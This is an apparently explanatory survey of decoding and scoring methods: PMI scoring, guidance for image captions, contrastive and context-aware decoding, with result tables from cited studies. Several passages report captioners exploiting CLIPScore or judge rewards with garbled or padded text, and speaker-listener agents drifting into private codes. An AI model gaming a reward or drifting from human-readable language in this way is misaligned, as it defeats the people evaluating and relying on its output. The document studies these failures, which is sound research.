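Even the repaired method produced both good and odd replies. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary chatbot answered "I don't know", while the repaired one answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." But it answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which is grammatical and more specific than the ordinary reply but doesn't make much sense.

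### Summaries with a switch

Another way to limit the penalty's damage is to apply it only when the model is uncertain. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suspected that summarisation models add unsupported details when they are uncertain about the next token and default to common words. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens. In one model, entropy averaged 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported detail and 2.39 at tokens that the article supported.

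Their method, conditional PMI decoding, scores each token by

log p(y|c) − λ · log p(y), if the entropy is at least τ
log p(y|c), otherwise

Here c is the article, and both predictions also depend on the summary so far. A separate language model computes p(y). The chosen threshold τ is about 3.6.

They tested the method on XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Leaving the PMI term on all the time reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the human-written summary, by 3.13%. With the switch, the loss was 0.977%. The table compares ordinary decoding with conditional PMI for a small model trained from scratch and for BART, a stronger pretrained model:

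| Measure | Small model | BART |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.252 → 0.249 | 0.372 → 0.372 |
| FACTScore (factuality) | 0.155 → 0.167 | 0.126 → 0.128 |
| FactCC (factuality) | 0.221 → 0.193 | 0.232 → 0.227 |

The two factuality measures disagree. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its underlying model was trained for XSum, while FactCC's was trained on other news articles. Their argument is reasonable, but it means only one automatic measure supports the claimed improvement, and for BART the change is tiny. They also chose their settings using 500 articles from the test set and did not have people judge the new summaries.

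Their example of a fatal crash shows both outcomes. In the article, a driver who had been drinking hit and killed a man on a motorbike. With conditional PMI, BART changed "a man" to "a drink-driver", which is more specific and true. The small model wrote that the driver had "crashed into a car which killed a couple". This error may have come from the article's report that the driver admitted to drinking "a couple of pints". PMI rewards words that the article makes more likely, even if the summary uses them to say something false.

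Later results with larger models were also modest. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) tested conditional PMI and a related method that subtracts the prediction made without the document. They found that these methods gave little or no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on tasks that need a lot of specialised training, such as turning tables into sentences.

### Choosing from a fixed list

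A program can answer a multiple-choice question without generating text by calculating the probability a language model gives each option and picking the highest. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argue that this penalises correct answers with unusual wording. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The model may give most of its probability to "a bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so a simpler word such as "puddle" can be picked instead.

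Their solution is to divide each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as "? the answer is:". They found that estimates without any prompt varied wildly, because language models don't learn to predict isolated fragments of text.

They tested this score, which is pure PMI, on 16 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Depending on the model, PMI gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets. These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3, in per cent correct:

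| Test | Highest probability | Average log probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Pure PMI can work here because the list restricts what it can choose, and people who write tests rarely include garbled options.

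A short list also limits the damage from errors in the baseline. If a model underestimates the baseline probability of one string in a thousand by a factor of ten, a list of four answers has about a 0.4% chance of containing such a string. A search through 10,000 candidate sentences will include about ten of them, and it will tend to select them because the error raises their scores.

HellaSwag is an exception because a language model wrote its wrong endings, and many are on topic but odd. Their oddness lowers p(y), which would help a program reject them, but PMI divides p(y) out. On ARC-Easy, many correct answers are stock phrases, so a high p(y) is evidence that an answer is right, and PMI discards that evidence too.

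### Choosing among a model's own drafts

Some tasks have too many possible answers to list. Dialogue state tracking, for example, turns a conversation into a record that a booking system can use, such as a four-star hotel with parking. King and Flanigan (2023), in *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking*, had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write these records as short Python programs. They sampled several drafts, kept the five most likely and chose the one with the highest value of

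p(y|c) / p(y)^β

Taking the logarithm of this gives Li and colleagues' dialogue score, with β in place of λ. Values of β between 0 and 1 worked better than pure PMI.

King and Flanigan also set a floor on the baseline probability, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Without the floor, a draft containing a rare value could have a tiny baseline probability and receive a very large bonus. With a floor of 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.5, dividing by the baseline can multiply a draft's score by at most 316.

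With 5% of the training data available for examples, the full system got 57.9% of records completely right, compared with 56.1% without the PMI step. With no training data, the figures were 46.7% and 46.0%. These gains are small and may come partly from considering five drafts, because the version without PMI took the most likely token at each step.

### When the correction lowers accuracy

If unusual wording is the problem, showing the model the options should help, because the prompt then contains the words to use. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues tested this with six models on three multiple-choice tests in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). They also worked out when competition between wordings can't affect the result. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 55% and "puddle" has 35%, only 10% is left. Even if all of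 that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined probability with "puddle" would be 45%, so "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable.

When the prompt listed lettered options, the models put nearly all their probability on those letters, so competing wordings had almost no effect. PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't show the options. But it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which were trained to follow instructions and did best when the prompt showed the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise against using PMI with such models. They also note that PMI penalises an answer that is correct for many other questions, because such an answer has a higher baseline probability.

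Much of the recent work on PMI scoring concerns base models, which continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, but adjusts for answer length on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. This split matches the pattern of successes and failures that Holtzman and colleagues found.

*SwaFlow* (2026) uses PMI for a different reason, which is to correct the scores of flow language models, which turn random noise into text. Some tokens are easier to recover from noise than others, whatever the prompt, and this difference would otherwise dominate the scores. Subtracting the score obtained with a blank prompt removes that effect. The conventional models in the same study don't need the correction.

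The choice of scoring rule can change many answers. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which uses PMI, three scoring rules gave the same answer only 58.0% of the time in one case and 63.4% in another.

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters each. It tested how clearly each method separated the best model from random guessing and whether scores rose steadily during training. PMI won 66% of its comparisons on separation from guessing but only 18% on steady improvement. On three larger models, its win rate on separation fell to 17%, though Qian and colleagues consider three models too few for a firm conclusion.

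Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested whether PMI removes the effect of wording. They trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same material, so that both should know the same things. When the models wrote their own answers to ARC-Easy questions, they scored almost equally. When a program picked the most probable listed answer, the English model led by 5.3 percentage points. PMI only reduced the gap to 4.4 points and lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%.

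Their alternative is to write several paraphrases of every option and score each option by its most probable version. The option "whirlpool bath" could then be scored by the probability of "bathtub", without dividing by a baseline. This reduced the gaps between the matched models to less than one percentage point on all their benchmarks.

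## What happens to image captions as the image is given more weight?

As the guidance scale γ rises, captions become more specific, then less accurate, and finally garbled, in the order that the three-caption calculation predicts. The fullest evidence comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who captioned the same photographs at several values of γ and measured several outcomes at each.

### How the experiment worked

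In their captioning model, an image encoder turns a photograph into a single list of numbers, and a text decoder writes a caption from that list. They first trained the model on labelled images and on web images with their alt text (the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures). They then fine-tuned it on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each.

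During fine-tuning, the image input was replaced with zeros in half of the examples, so the model also learned p(y), the probability of a caption without the image. The model writes a caption by choosing the token with the highest combined score at each step, using its predictions with and without the image.

Three of their measures matter most here:

- CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording overlaps with the captions people wrote for the same photograph.
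- CLIPScore comes from CLIP, a separate network that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and compares them. A higher score means a closer match between caption and image.
- Recall@1 is the share of captions for which CLIP's closest match, among 5,000 test photographs, is the right one.

Recall@1 is the nearest of the three to PMI, which also measures how well a caption identifies its image.

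### From tulips to "punchov glass"

| γ | Recall@1 | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 0.775 | 126.1 | 9.6 |
| 1.5 | 36.6% | 0.796 | 113.2 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 44.6% | 0.808 | 78.6 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 49.4% | 0.808 | 41.7 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 44.7% | 0.782 | 17.3 | 19.9 |

For one photograph, the caption at γ = 1 was "a vase filled with red and yellow flowers". At γ = 2 it was "tulips in a clear glass vase on a tablecloth", and at γ = 3 "tulips in a clear punchov glass setting on doily".

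Up to γ = 2, the captions identify their photographs better without getting longer. At γ = 4, they are about twice as long on average, and their lengths vary widely. The words also get longer, from 4.6 characters per word at γ = 1 to 5.4 at γ = 2 and 8.1 at γ = 4 (average characters divided by average words). Part of this increase probably comes from nonsense words, such as "misshappi" and "dingroomy", which the model builds by joining fragments of real words.

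Other captions at γ = 3 use real words that fit the image but combine them into false phrases, as in the summary of the fatal crash. One describes sheep near piles of hay as "bales of sheep", and another turns a calico cat on a laptop into a "calico laptop".

Kornblith and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the captions at γ = 1 and γ = 2 for 4,945 photographs. When a survey asked only which caption was better, or only which was more descriptive, the raters split almost evenly. When a single survey asked both questions, 50.5% judged the γ = 1 caption better and 46.6% the γ = 2 caption. In that survey, 52.7% found the γ = 2 caption more descriptive and 45.8% the γ = 1 caption. An 18-point gain in recall therefore made little difference to human readers. The raters saw no captions from γ = 1.5, where recall had already risen by 10 points and CIDEr had fallen much less than at γ =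 2.

### Right and wrong breed names

A caption can identify its photograph and still contain false details. To check accuracy, Kornblith and colleagues captioned 8,580 photographs of dogs from 120 breeds and counted how often the captions named a breed and how often the name was correct. Multiplying the two gives the last two columns:

| γ | Captions naming a breed | Names that are correct | Right name, share of all captions | Wrong name, share of all captions |
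|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 61.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 15.9% | 69.7% | 11.1% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 58.5% | 24.8% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 53.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

Accuracy changes little between γ = 1 and γ = 2, which makes guidance look almost free. But the model names a breed 22 times as often, so right and wrong names both multiply. (The 61.7% is also uncertain, since it rests on only about 163 captions.)

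The extra names become less reliable as γ rises. Correct names make up 71% of the increase between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5, 52% between γ = 1.5 and γ = 2, and 44% between γ = 2 and γ = 3. Even 44% is far better than guessing among 120 breeds, so the model does recognise something about the dogs.

The best setting depends on how harmful a wrong breed name is. Suppose a caption earns one point for the right breed and zero for naming no breed. If a wrong breed loses one point, γ = 2 scores highest, with a net 7.2 points per 100 captions, compared with 6.3 at γ = 1.5 and 4.4 at γ = 3. If a wrong breed loses two points, γ = 1.5 scores highest, with a net 1.4 points per 100 captions, while γ = 2 loses 10.4.

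### Why retrieval eventually falls

If the probabilities were exact and the search covered every possible caption, the winning caption's PMI could never fall as γ rose. In the experiment, recall with CLIP dropped from 49.4% at γ = 3 to 44.7% at γ = 4. Recall also fell with two other retrieval models, including the captioning model itself (from 77.7% to 74.7%), so CLIP's difficulty with garbled text can't fully explain the drop.

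Kornblith and colleagues suggest that the difference between the model's two predictions is a noisy estimate of PMI. That would fit the earlier calculations, in which a higher γ magnified errors in the probabilities. Searching the whole vocabulary and choosing one token at a time may add to the problem, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Another experiment replaced the log p(y) term, which keeps captions fluent, with the prediction of a separate language model given ten detailed example captions. The gain for the MS-COCO captioner was small. Compared with ordinary guidance at γ = 1.6, recall rose from 39.0% to 39.6% and CIDEr from 109.3 to 114.4.

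The change had a larger effect on a captioner trained only on web data and image labels. With 50 example captions from MS-COCO, its CIDEr rose from 21.8 to 59.7. The captions were more grammatical but contained invented details, such as a zebra in a photograph of two elephants.

Under ordinary guidance, the same captioner invented a different kind of detail, the name of a specific park. It placed those elephants in "the ruha national park" at γ = 2 and in "chobe np" at γ = 3. Ruaha is in Tanzania and Chobe is in Botswana, so at least one caption is wrong. A caption that names an African park probably belongs to a photograph of wildlife, so the name has a high PMI with such a photograph even if nothing in the picture shows where it was taken.

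### Training captioners to match their images

In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) trained a captioner to maximise CLIPScore instead of using guidance. CLIPScore is related to PMI because CLIP learned by matching each image to its own text among many others, and the optimal scoring function for that task is, in theory, PMI plus a constant. Training makes a sampled caption more likely if CLIP scores it higher than the caption the model produces by always choosing the most likely token.

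They compared five ways of training on MS-COCO:

| Training aim | CLIPScore | Recall@1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate human captions | 0.758 | 21.8% | 110.3 |
| Maximise CIDEr | 0.759 | 20.9% | 124.9 |
| Maximise CLIPScore | 0.860 | 42.5% | 11.2 |
| CLIPScore plus a grammar score | 0.793 | 35.8% | 71.0 |
| CLIPScore plus CIDEr | 0.772 | 24.4% | 124.6 |

Training on CLIPScore alone doubled recall but ruined the text. The caption for a view of an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Guidance at γ = 2 reached a similar recall with a CIDEr of 78.6. The two captioners differ in other ways, but we would expect this gap in text quality if training gives a model more freedom than guidance does to find strings that get undeservedly high CLIPScores. Many such strings score well because, as *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language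 Evaluation and Training* (2024) points out, CLIP is good at matching a set of words to an image but disregards syntax.

Cho and colleagues made the grammar score by repeating, removing and shuffling words in human captions, then training CLIP's text encoder to tell the damaged captions from the originals. Adding this score to the reward kept about two-thirds of the gain in recall over the CIDEr-trained captioner. Adding CIDEr instead also repaired the text, but kept only about a sixth of the gain.

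*L-CLIPScore* (2025) found the same pattern with a compressed version of CLIP. Replacing CIDEr with the match score as the reward raised the match score from 76.3 to 82.3, but CIDEr fell from 114.5 to 47.2 and the captions filled up with repeated words for visible things. A reward with 70% of its weight on the match score and 30% on CIDEr prevented the collapse, giving a CIDEr of 116.7 but a match score of only 78.0. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) instead trains the reward model to recognise bad grammar.

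A related reward, self-retrieval, makes the competing images explicit. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) used it to make captions less like templates. In the version from *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023), a frozen copy of CLIP tries to pick out the original image from a set that also contains distractors. The reward is

log { exp m(y, c) / Σ exp m(y, c′) }

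where m is CLIP's match score and the sum runs over the original image and the distractors. This is the log of the probability that CLIP picks the right image. Like the reward that compares several signals, it has a ceiling, so a caption that already beats every distractor gains almost nothing from further detail. The choice of distractors therefore sets how specific the captions need to be. Among photographs of furniture, "a dog" would do, but among other dogs the captioner needs to mention the breed or the slipper.

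### When speaker and listener invent a language

Self-retrieval resembles a reference game, in which a speaker describes one of several images and a listener tries to pick it out. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) built such a game from pairs of cartoon scenes and rewarded the speaker whenever the listener chose correctly.

Ordinary English is good enough to distinguish similar scenes. People who heard a randomly chosen human caption for one of two such scenes picked the right scene 81% of the time. When the human speaker could see both scenes and choose the caption that best distinguished them, listeners were right 97% of the time.

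Because the reward doesn't require English, a speaker trained from scratch on the reward alone develops its own code of arbitrary symbols, and one that starts as a captioning model can gradually lose its English, a failure known as language drift. If the listener is learning at the same time, it can adapt to the new meanings, so both keep earning rewards while their messages become useless to anyone else. In a toy game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), for example, some incorrect messages still led to the right objects.

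Lazaridou and colleagues tried several defences, including a fixed listener trained beforehand on human captions and a penalty for moving away from the original captioning model. The most successful defence in games with people was to freeze the captioning model and train the speaker only to choose among 20 of its captions, which prevents the speaker from inventing words.

The speaker and listener can drift in how they use captions, even when the captions are fluent and accurate. For instance, the speaker might learn to mention a tree whenever the target scene contains a bear. The caption would be true, and a listener trained with that speaker would choose the right scene, but a person might choose the wrong one. Drift can also be mild. In *Know your audience* (2022), a speaker that adapted to particular listeners remained mostly understandable, with occasional repetition and odd grammar.

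### Do reference captions penalise good detail?

A low CIDEr score doesn't always mean a bad caption. The human captions in MS-COCO mostly mention the main objects, so a caption that adds a correct detail overlaps with them less. For a photograph of cyclists, the captioner that Cho and colleagues trained with the grammar score mentioned a blue sign that was in the picture but in none of the five human captions. CLIP found the right image from a human caption only 29.5% of the time, and the captions from Kornblith and colleagues passed that level at γ = 1.2.

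More detailed references can change the ranking. Cho and colleagues had five people describe each of 1,000 images in detail. The captioner with the grammar score had a CIDEr of 19.3 against these descriptions, compared with 12.8 for the CIDEr-trained captioner. People also preferred the grammar-score captions, choosing them in 51.0% of comparisons and the others in 30.8%, although this test covered only 50 images. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) calls CIDEr highly unreliable for detailed captions.

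Kornblith and colleagues attribute the problem to the usual definition of captioning, where the goal is to produce the text an annotator would have written rather than a substitute for the picture. Their human ratings support this at γ = 2, where CIDEr fell by 38% but people had almost no preference. The argument doesn't explain the scores at γ = 4, where the captions contain gibberish. Using detailed references doesn't fully solve the problem either. The captioner trained on CLIPScore alone produced garbled text but scored 13.9 against such references, slightly above the captioner trained on CIDEr.

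### Measuring detail and invention together

*When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026) measures the specificity of longer captions separately from their accuracy. It uses CLIP to rank 5,000 photographs by how well they match a description, and counts the description as more specific the higher its own photograph ranks. The correct photograph had an average rank of 12 for descriptions that combined details from five human captions, and 34 for padded versions of a single caption. People preferred the detailed descriptions to padded ones of the same length.

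To see whether false details could improve the ranking, Kapur and colleagues planted errors in 37 accurate descriptions. The average rank worsened from 17 to 31, which suggests that arbitrary errors don't help. But they warn that a false detail is most likely to go unnoticed if it singles out the photograph. Training a captioner on this measure would push it toward such details.

*CAPEval* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) scores captions against checklists of facts from long human descriptions of 300 images. Coverage is the share of those facts that a caption addresses, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of the addressed facts that it gets right. Among open-source captioners, coverage ranged from 41.2% to 68.5% and precision from 45.1% to 86.1%, and captioners with higher coverage did not consistently have higher or lower precision. When Liu and colleagues trained other models on captions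 from ten captioners, coverage better predicted how well those models understood images overall, and precision better predicted how well they generated them.

Combining accuracy and completeness in one reward can hide a trade-off between them. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), captioners trained on a judge's overall score made fewer false claims partly by writing shorter captions that left out more facts. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *CapRL* that captioners can exploit such judges with either long-winded or very brief captions. They instead reward a caption when a language model can use it to answer questions about the image without seeing the image.

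*ClaimDiff-RL* instead has the judge list individual errors and rate how serious each one is. Compared with equal penalties for all errors, larger penalties for serious ones reduced invented claims from an average of 2.18 per caption to 1.32, but increased missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

The trade-off also varies within a caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided long captions into quarters and checked each sentence against a human description. All six captioners tested made errors more often in the middle, where the captions add fine details, than at the start. The endings were often vague, with sentences such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant".

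They then compared two rewards. The first gave more weight to details that came later in the caption, and the second rewarded supported detail in the middle and separately penalised vague endings. In the final quarter of the caption, the first reward produced slightly fewer vague sentences (30.7% against 32.9%) but more false ones (29.1% against 23.5%).

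## When does contrastive decoding help a language model, and when does it mislead it?

The captioning methods compared one model's predictions with and without an image. Contrastive decoding originally compared a large language model with a small one and rewarded whatever the large model added. Related methods instead reward whatever an input, such as a document or a prompt, adds.

All these methods help when the extra ability or input makes the right answer more likely. They mislead the model when the document is wrong, or when both predictions already favoured the right answer, because the difference between the predictions doesn't raise the score of an answer they agree on.

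### A large model minus a small one

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones. Li and colleagues (not the team behind the dialogue study) therefore expected that subtracting a small model's log probabilities from a large one's would suppress both problems. In one example, the large model gave a substantial probability to repeating "Honolulu" or "Hawaii", which were already in the text. The subtraction favoured "1961", a correct continuation with a probability of only 10%.

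The raw difference also rewards implausible tokens. At the same point in the text, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion. The small model gave it a probability about 37,500 times lower, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. The raw difference also scores easy, correct tokens too low. After "unic", both models were about 99% sure that the next token was "orn", which completes "unicorn", so the difference was only 0.0006, lower than the scores of bad continuations.

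The plausibility constraint fixes both problems. The cut-off is a tenth of the top token's probability, and "NetMessage" falls far below it. After "unic", "orn" has a probability of about 0.99, so the cut-off is about 0.099. All other tokens share the remaining 1%, so only "orn" is left and its score doesn't matter.

The same threshold of 0.1 removes only the garbled string from the three captions for the spaniel photograph. "A spaniel" then wins at every γ above 2.26, whereas without the threshold it loses again above 3.31. This holds however badly the program estimates the garbled string's baseline probability.

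The threshold is also easier to set than γ, since any value from about 0.0002 to 0.16 gives the same winner among the three. The more detailed slipper caption remains eligible only if the threshold is below about 0.017. In practice the constraint excludes less than these figures suggest, because it applies to one token at a time, and each word of a rare sentence can be fairly likely given the words before it.

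Li and colleagues removed the constraint in a test with GPT-2 XL as the large model. MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Their measure of variety rose from 0.89 to its maximum of 1.0, because incoherent text contains little repetition.

With the constraint, human judges preferred the method's text to text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that picks at random among the likelier tokens. They chose it 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The judges didn't check facts, though. One passage about Sonic the Hedgehog stayed on topic but described a 1992 expansion pack for Sonic CD, which came out in 1993.

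Contrastive decoding works only if the small model makes the same kinds of mistake as the large one. When Li and colleagues replaced the small model with a crude one that looks only at short runs of words, MAUVE fell to 0.73. Subtracting a small summarisation model produced worse summaries than ordinary search, because the summaries that model rated most likely were already good.

In the main experiments, the small model was given only the last token of the prompt, so the score partly rewarded tokens that the prompt made more likely. Giving it the whole prompt made little difference to the judges' ratings, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the gap in ability between the two models.

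### Better reasoning, slightly worse recall

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried the method on problems with right answers. They kept the constraint at 0.1 and used a gentler score:

(1 + β) · log p(y; large model) − β · log p(y; small model)

Their usual setting, β = 0.5, corresponds to γ = 1.5 with the small model as the baseline. These are results for LLaMA-65B with a 1.5-billion-parameter model subtracted, in per cent correct:

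| Test | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 51.0 | 56.8 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense reasoning) | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 72.2 | 69.9 |
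| OpenBookQA (factual recall) | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| Bare arithmetic | 58.4 | 57.6 |

On GSM8K, contrastive decoding gave no consistent improvement unless the model wrote out its reasoning. O'Brien and Lewis suspect that scores on MATH didn't improve because the problems were too hard for the large model as well, leaving little for the subtraction to amplify.

With the contrast strength β set to 1, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 44.6%, below that of ordinary decoding. Subtracting a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the smaller one also lowered accuracy.

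Contrastive decoding reduced copying from the prompt. Both models saw the question, and a small model can copy from it too, so subtracting the small model's scores probably penalised copying. When O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers by hand, contrastive decoding produced slightly fewer missing steps (20 against 22) and misunderstandings (21 against 24) than decoding without it, but more arithmetic errors (8 against 4). These counts are too small to establish the cause.

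The constraint alone doesn't explain the gains. Taking the majority answer from 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem gave 68.0% with ordinary sampling and 74.0% with contrastive decoding, while the constraint without the subtraction brought no significant improvement. (In some image-language models, by contrast, the constraint accounts for the gains.)

The losses on factual recall are small, but the "unicorn" problem could explain them. A small model also assigns high probability to many common facts, so the subtraction gives them low scores. The constraint protects a fact only when the large model assigns it enough probability to exclude the alternatives.

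### More weight on the prompt

Guidance for language models applies the common score to a single model, with the prompt as the signal. In benchmark tests by Sanchez and colleagues, the baseline p(y) was the same model given only the last token of the prompt. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. LLaMA-65B improved from 79.7% to 84.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, but fell from 84.8% to 83.0% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and from 73.3% to 71.8% on TriviaQA, a recall test. TriviaQA results also fell when the baseline was a smaller model.

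In code generation, guidance reduced the variety of the model's solutions. With a small code model at γ = 1.1, the share of programming tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 11.0% to 11.8%, but the share solved at least once in 100 attempts fell from 22.0% to 20.1%. At γ = 2, both shares fell, to 8.6% and 17.6%. Some tasks that the model had occasionally solved now went unsolved in all 100 attempts, much as high guidance removed the paler strawberries in the earlier example.

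A much higher setting worked for chatbots. Sanchez and colleagues asked a chatbot to answer in a certain manner, such as sadly, and used its default instructions as the baseline. At γ = 3, people judged the guided reply better at following the instruction in 75% of comparisons, with no loss of relevance to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. The useful range may be so different because a program can fail if one token is wrong, whereas a sad reply can take many forms.

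### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Context-aware decoding applies the same score to a document and keeps the question in both predictions. Shi and colleagues tested it on two sets of deliberate conflicts. NQ-Swap takes questions with supporting documents and replaces the answer in each document with another name, which then counts as correct. MemoTrap asks for familiar sayings with unfamiliar endings, such as "Better late than" with the last word "early". The instruction plays the part of the document there. Both use γ = 2. The third test below, NQ, has the original documents:

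| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

FLAN-T5, which already used documents well, gained less, and it lost three points when there was no conflict. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's training on that dataset.

They also reported large gains on news summaries, but their baseline sampled at random from the more likely tokens. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) found that always taking the most likely token was a stronger baseline. Context-aware decoding did not improve on that baseline for Llama3-70B on the same collection of news articles (24.8 against 24.9 on ROUGE-L, the overlap measure), but it raised the factual consistency of meeting summaries from 76.7 to 83.9.

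Copying can return when only one of the two predictions is conditioned on the text, as happened in one of those meeting summaries. When asked about a budget report, the model copied a line of the transcript almost word for word, then invented a speaker who introduced himself as the city manager.

### Documents that add nothing

Context-aware decoding should leave token scores unchanged when a document adds nothing, but a model's predictions with and without the document rarely match exactly. Wang and colleagues measured how much the method reorders the model's 20 most likely tokens, using a correlation where 1 means no change. The correlation was 0.56 when the document contradicted the model's memory and 0.57 when they agreed, so the method disturbed the ranking about equally in both cases.

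*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives an example of contrastive decoding misleading a model. Llama-3.1-8B was asked who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man* and was given a passage containing "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". It answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary decoding but "Zooey Rice" with context-aware decoding.

For example, suppose the passage raises the probability of the right answer, "Rashida Jones", from 0.80 to 0.85, and that of a wrong answer, "Zooey Rice", from 0.01 to 0.10. At γ = 2, their weights are 0.85²/0.80 = 0.90 and 0.10²/0.01 = 1.00, so the wrong answer wins. A plausibility constraint of 0.1 wouldn't help, because the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.085 and "Zooey Rice" is above it. The right answer was already likely without the passage, so the passage could hardly make it more likely.

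A misleading document does more damage. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, paired questions with three kinds of document. Some restated the right answer, others offered a plausible wrong detail, and a third group gave the right answer to questions that the model had got wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of exactly matching answers were:

| Document | No document used | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD |
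|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the answer | 58.4 | 77.6 | 60.4 | 80.0 |
| Misleading | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 | 31.4 |
| Corrects an error | 3.0 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 55.4 |

Context-aware decoding gained about one point where the document was needed, and lost 17 and 25 points elsewhere. Exact matching exaggerates some of these losses because it penalizes correct answers that are worded differently. But even with an AI judge, context-aware decoding scored 32.5% on misleading documents, compared with 51.3% for ordinary decoding.

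The same weakness appears when models answer questions about images. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a fixed-strength contrast on this task. The contrast beat most earlier decoding methods when the retrieved text was good, but its performance dropped significantly as retrieval got worse.

### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

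AdaCAD sets a new strength at every token, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document. This divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. In the notation used here, γ is 1 plus the divergence.

To test it, Wang and colleagues compared NQ-Swap with a set called NQ-Synth, where they edited each document to state the model's own answer. In both sets, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the document. Llama3-70B scored:

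| Method | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Context-aware decoding, γ = 2 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

COIECD first classifies each case as a conflict or not, then applies one of two rules. It did worse than ordinary decoding on both sets.

The best choice depends on how common conflicts are. From these figures, ordinary decoding has the highest average if fewer than about 14% of questions involve a conflict. AdaCAD is best between 14% and 57%, and fixed-strength decoding is best above that. Results on ordinary question sets fit this pattern. With Llama3-70B, ordinary decoding averaged 68.6% over five datasets, excluding NQ-Swap, compared with 68.4% for AdaCAD and 50.7% for fixed-strength decoding.

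AdaCAD avoids the "Zooey Rice" mistake. If we group all other answers into one, the divergence in that example is about 0.06, so γ is only 1.06 and "Rashida Jones" scores well above "Zooey Rice".

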